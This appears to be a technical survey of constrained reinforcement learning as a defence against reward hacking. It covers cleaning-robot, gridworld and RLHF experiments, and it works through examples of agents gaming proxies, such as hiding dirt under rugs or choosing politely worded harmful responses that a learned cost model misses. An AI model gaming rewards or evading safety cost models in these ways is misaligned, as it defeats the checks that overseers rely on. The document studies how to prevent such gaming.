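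Some requirements are naturally expressed as limits. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal in a game-like arena while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. They first subtracted a penalty for each broken requirement, trying seven weights per penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

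With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced a policy that met the requirement, and many of these policies also navigated well. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer search might have found one, but each new requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven.

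Roy and colleagues propose a cost of 1 for each step with the unwanted behaviour and 0 for every other step, so that the average cost is the frequency of the behaviour. A requirement to stay off the lava 99 per cent of the time then becomes a limit of 0.01 on the average cost, and the Lagrange multipliers set the weights during training. Limits on other kinds of cost can be hard to guess. In one earlier experiment that Roy and colleagues cite, researchers first had to train without constraints to learn what costs were typical.

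*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, accepts that soft preferences and some proxy quantities have no clear threshold. It adds that a model can violate a constraint on new data even if it satisfied that constraint in training, though penalties have the same weakness. It objects to treating a non-negotiable requirement as one side of a fixed trade-off.

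### The difficulty moves to the cost

Laidlaw and colleagues agree that constraints can prevent misbehaviour under a flawed reward, but object that they only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. Adjustable multipliers largely solve the problem of specifying weights, but the constraints must still be specified, and Roy and colleagues concede that a cost function can also lead to unforeseen behaviour.

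Even the limit on lava has a loophole. Suppose the fastest route to the goal takes 100 steps, 5 of them on lava. That is 5 per cent, and the limit is 1 per cent. If the agent first stands still for 400 steps on safe ground, only 5 of its 500 steps are on lava, so it meets the limit while crossing as much lava as before. A designer who noticed this loophole could close it by limiting the number of lava steps per episode instead.

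For language models, the cost is often a learned proxy too. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which developers fit a separate reward model to people's comparisons for each objective. They then maximise one model's score and set minimum scores for the others. A constraint on harmfulness therefore limits a model's estimate of harmfulness, which can be wrong in the same ways as any other reward model's estimates.

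### A robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a test with a known gap between the proxy and the true reward. A simulated robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time, or cover dirt with a rug. Each episode lasts 40 steps.

The true reward is 1 for each unit delivered to the bin, so the maximum is 4. The proxy reward is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that are empty or covered. This count starts at 20, because it excludes the dirty cells and the bin, and can rise to 24.

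The sensor allows two exploits. Covering a unit of dirt raises the reading by 1, and so does picking one up and never delivering it. Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt averaged a reading of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the policy that used neither exploit averaged a reading of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6.

The cost is 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each unit of dirt then contributes as follows:

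| What happens to the dirt | Rise in proxy | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot picks it up but doesn't deliver it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the rise in proxy equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up all the dirt gives Osei's identity for a whole episode:

total rise in proxy reward = total true reward + total cost

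Osei trained two agents that learn Q-values with a neural network. The reward at each step was the change in the sensor reading minus λ times the cost, plus a small bonus for approaching the next dirt or the bin. This kind of bonus doesn't change which policy is best. The baseline agent had λ = 0 and the constrained agent had λ = 2. Osei kept λ fixed throughout training, so the method is a fixed penalty rather than a constraint with an adjustable multiplier.

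| Final policy | Baseline | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| True reward (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |
| Reported cost | 2 | 1 |
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |

Both agents ended with the same sensor reading, so a designer who watched only the sensor could not have told them apart.

### How much the cost already contained

The identity also means that subtracting the cost from the rise in proxy, with a weight of 1, gives exactly the true reward. Although Osei stresses that the agent never received the true reward during training, the cost supplied everything the proxy lacked. Osei used a weight of 2, which makes the total equal to the true reward minus the cost, so each exploit is worth −1 instead of 0.

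Osei could write this cost because the exploits were already known. Suppose the robot could also make all four dirty cells read as clean by shining a light into the sensor. The proxy would rise by 4, but the true reward and the cost would both be 0. The identity would no longer hold, and anyone who relied on it would conclude that the robot had delivered four units.

If a program enforces a hard cap of K on the cost in every episode, then by the identity, the true reward is at least the rise in proxy minus K. For example, if the proxy rises by 3 and the cap is 1, the robot must have delivered at least two units. Osei proves this bound but does not train an agent with such a cap.

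Any cap K of 2 or more still leaves the proxy hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. With K = 2, one permitted policy delivers two units, for a proxy rise of 2 and a true reward of 2. Another delivers one and covers two, for a proxy rise of 3 but a true reward of 1. With K = 0, the two rewards agree for every permitted policy. Whenever some policy meets a limit on average cost with room to spare, the permitted policies still form a set with volume, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies there too.

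The constrained agent also did not completely stop exploiting the sensor. It never covered dirt, so its one unit of cost must come from dirt it was still carrying at the end, but the paper's discussion describes the final policy as free of abandonment. Discounting may explain the leftover dirt. The identity uses undiscounted totals, but training weighted a reward t steps ahead by 0.95ᵗ. If the robot picks up a unit with 30 steps left, it gains 1 immediately, while the penalty of 2 at the end counts for only 2 × 0.95³⁰, or about 0.43. The network's input also doesn't include the time, so the agent can't adjust its behaviour to how soon the penalty will come.

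The baseline's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since a final reading of 23 is a rise of 3 but the paper reports 2. If the robot had covered two units and was still carrying a third, the rise and the cost would both be 3 and the identity would still hold.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the constrained agent also trained for 60 per cent longer and learned from 20 demonstration episodes by an honest policy. These episodes made up half of every training batch. The paper mentions demonstrations only as part of the constrained method, but doesn't state that the baseline had none. They clearly mattered, because when an earlier version of the program accidentally overwrote them, the true reward fell back towards the baseline's level despite the penalty. The penalty removes the incentive to cover dirt, but the robot apparently needed demonstrations to keep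 delivering dirt. An agent with demonstrations and no penalty would have shown how much each contributed. The results also come from a single layout, and Osei makes no claim about others.

### Capping the proxy reward

A designer who can't identify an exploit can still limit how far training raises the proxy score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, 2024) look for the score at which each proxy stops tracking quality, then train the model to reach that score but not exceed it.

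The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two proxy rewards. One, METEOR, measures how closely the words match the real next line. The other is 1 if a classifier finds the same intent in both lines, such as asking a question, and 0 if it doesn't. They used the average of several other automatic measures, half for word overlap and half for diversity, as a substitute for the true reward. They chose these measures because their average rises and then falls as each proxy increases, so the experiment can test a remedy for over-optimisation but can't show how common the problem is.

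To find the caps, they trained models on each proxy alone without a KL penalty and recorded all the scores during training. They then fitted a curved surface that predicts the true reward from the two proxy scores. Its highest point gave caps of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These caps worked better than caps found for each proxy separately, because the two proxies are correlated.

The most successful version minimises the model's KL divergence from the original while requiring both scores to equal their caps. Its multipliers can become negative, so training can penalise a score above its cap. A version that treats the caps as minimum scores did almost as well, although its intent score drifted past the cap. Both beat ordinary training with a KL penalty, for which the researchers had also used ten preliminary runs to choose the weights. A third version, which maximises both proxies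 and only forbids scores above the caps, did worse than the other two. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

The caps have to be fairly accurate. With caps 10 per cent lower, the true reward levelled off too early. With caps 10 per cent higher, the model pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful, and its true reward was worse.

Another version searches for the caps during a single run twice the usual length. It tries three pairs of caps, measures the true reward for each, replaces the worst pair and repeats. This saved computation, but the search sometimes settled on a local optimum. Every version needs at least occasional access to the true reward, which Moskovitz and colleagues name as a weakness.

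With a single proxy, the policy closest to the reference for a given average proxy reward is the KL penalty's optimal policy π* for some β. Capping the average proxy reward therefore gives one of the same policies as the penalty. In the earlier example with three responses, the best β corresponds to a cap of about 1.22. That cap gives the same true reward as the penalty, because it limits only the average and doesn't separate the exploit from the better answer. With several proxies, the multipliers also set the relative weights of the proxies, which β alone can't do.

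*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to one reward model based on a large language model. It finds the cap by training without a KL penalty and checking the results with a gold reward model. Because this test uses only one reward model, it mainly shows whether a cap is easier to choose than β or makes training more stable.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

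Designers can also try to learn a constraint from the behaviour of someone who already follows the unwritten rules. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges to a goal. The reward favours the shorter bridge, but an expert takes the longer one, so there is probably a reason to avoid the shorter one, which in this example is a lion standing on it.

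Their method trains a network, ζ, that gives each pair of state and action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The program alternates between two steps. First it trains a policy to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost, based on 1 − ζ, under a very small limit. Then it adjusts the network to increase

the average over the expert's episodes of the sum of ln ζ − the average over the policy's episodes of the sum of ln ζ

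If the expert and the policy visit a pair equally often, the two terms cancel for that pair. If the policy steps backwards 20 times per episode and the expert never does, the second term drives ζ for that step towards zero. An extra term favours values near 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method against reward hacking in LapGridWorld, where an agent is meant to drive clockwise around a track and gets 3 points each time it enters a golden tile. An agent trained on this reward alone stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than an expert who drove properly. With the learned cost, the agent matched the expert, both here and in two tasks with simulated robots.

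A simpler method did much worse. It trained a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an unconstrained agent's and used that classifier as the cost. Anwar and colleagues do not establish why it did worse. One possible reason is that a classifier trained beforehand has seen only the unconstrained agent's exploits, so the policy can still find others. The full method retrains the cost against the policy's current behaviour, so it can learn to forbid exploits that nobody has identified.

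The method needs expert demonstrations, and it treats whatever the expert doesn't do as suspect, including strategies that are unusual but better. Its derivation assumes a deterministic environment. The learned cost depends only on the current state and action, so it can't rule out an exploit made of ordinary actions in an unusual order without also forbidding some of the expert's own actions.

Learned costs can also be too strict. Anwar and colleagues learned costs with a four-legged robot, then transferred them to a different robot and to one with two disabled legs. With the cost from their own method, both robots performed as well as an expert. The costs from two comparison methods prevented every violation, but the robots then earned less reward than they would have with no constraint.

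### What users expect

An exploit often looks strange, so users' expectations might help to expose one. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, train policies to be explicable, that is, to behave as users expect:

maximise J(π, u) subject to J(π, R) ≥ d₀ and J(π, C) ≤ d₁

Here u scores how well the behaviour matches users' expectations, R is the task reward and C is a safety cost. The objective is u, and the designers still have to supply C and both limits. The experiments assume that u is already available. An earlier method learns u by showing people pairs of episodes and asking which one they would expect.

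In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal on a floor with hazardous areas and boxes. The user thought the boxes were fragile but didn't know that the areas were dangerous. A robot trained only on the task reward pushed a box aside. Robots trained on the user's expectations, alone or added to the task reward, left the boxes alone but drove through the hazardous areas. The constrained robot avoided both. A constraint based only on this user's expectations would have protected the boxes but not kept the robot out of the hazardous areas.

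A second experiment tested the minimum task reward, d₀. The user expected the robot to press two buttons before going to the goal. The robot pressed both when there was no minimum, losing much of its task reward on the detour, but pressed only the nearer one when the minimum applied. The minimum would also limit how much task reward a policy could give up to exploit an error in u. But these experiments did not use a u learned from real people, so they don't show how common such errors are.

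Drivers would expect the car on the motorway ramp to merge, so a score for expected behaviour could discourage stopping even if nobody had thought of a blocked ramp as an exploit. The score would not help with the cleaning robot if the user saw only a tidy floor. Hanni and colleagues add that their safety limits hold only on average, and that conflicting limits can make the search for a policy fail.

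### Exploiting a learned cost

Adding a cost c(y) to the objective with a KL penalty changes the best policy to

π*(y) = reference(y) × exp([r(y) − λ × c(y)]/β) / Z

If a learned cost is e points too low for some response, the error multiplies the odds of the policy choosing that response over an accurately scored one by exp(λe/β). With λ = 2, β = 1 and an error of 3 points, the factor is about 400. The multiplier λ rises while the measured cost is over the limit, which increases this factor for any response whose cost is underestimated.

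For example, suppose the average cost must not exceed 0.1 and a model can give three responses:

| Response | Reward | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful but politely worded | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Without the third response, and ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy is harmful 10 per cent of the time. With the third response, the best policy gives it every time. Its learned cost is 0, well within the limit, but its true cost is 1, the same as with no constraint.

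Constraining a learned score puts less pressure on it than maximising it would. Once the policy is well within the limit, the multiplier falls to zero and lowering the learned cost further no longer improves the training objective, whereas raising a proxy reward always does. If the learned cost is too high, the policy becomes needlessly cautious, while a learned cost that is too low permits harm.

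If a cost model underestimates the cost of some responses, the remedy is to find those responses and correct the model, as Dai and colleagues tried to do between rounds of Safe RLHF. Explanations could make that search more systematic. However, Beigi and colleagues' method needed examples of an exploit before it could flag and limit the features involved, and a policy could still exploit unflagged features.

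### Exploits nobody has named

A cost that measures a harm covers more exploits than one that lists ways of causing it. A limit on the time drivers wait at the ramp applies whether the car blocks the ramp by stopping, by driving very slowly or in some unforeseen way. Osei's cost lists two actions and misses a third. Directly measuring the dirt that never reaches the bin would cover all three, but it would require a sensor that can detect dirt under rugs and inside the robot. Designers who had that sensor could also use it for the reward.

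Someone still has to think of a harm before it can be measured. People can sometimes judge that one policy behaves worse than another without having listed the harm first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such judgements to repair the proxy reward instead of adding a constraint. Under the assumptions of their proof, the repaired reward is not hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But the people comparing the policies have to be able to see the difference, and they could miss dirt under a rug as easily as the sensor does.

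A KL or chi-squared penalty for leaving the reference policy applies even if nobody has recognised the exploit. If the cost model in Safe RLHF failed to flag a response like the polite but harmful one in the example, only the KL penalty would discourage it, which may be too weak. With β = 0.1, always giving a response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times incurs a penalty of 0.69, less than the 2 points of reward that the response gains over an ordinary answer.
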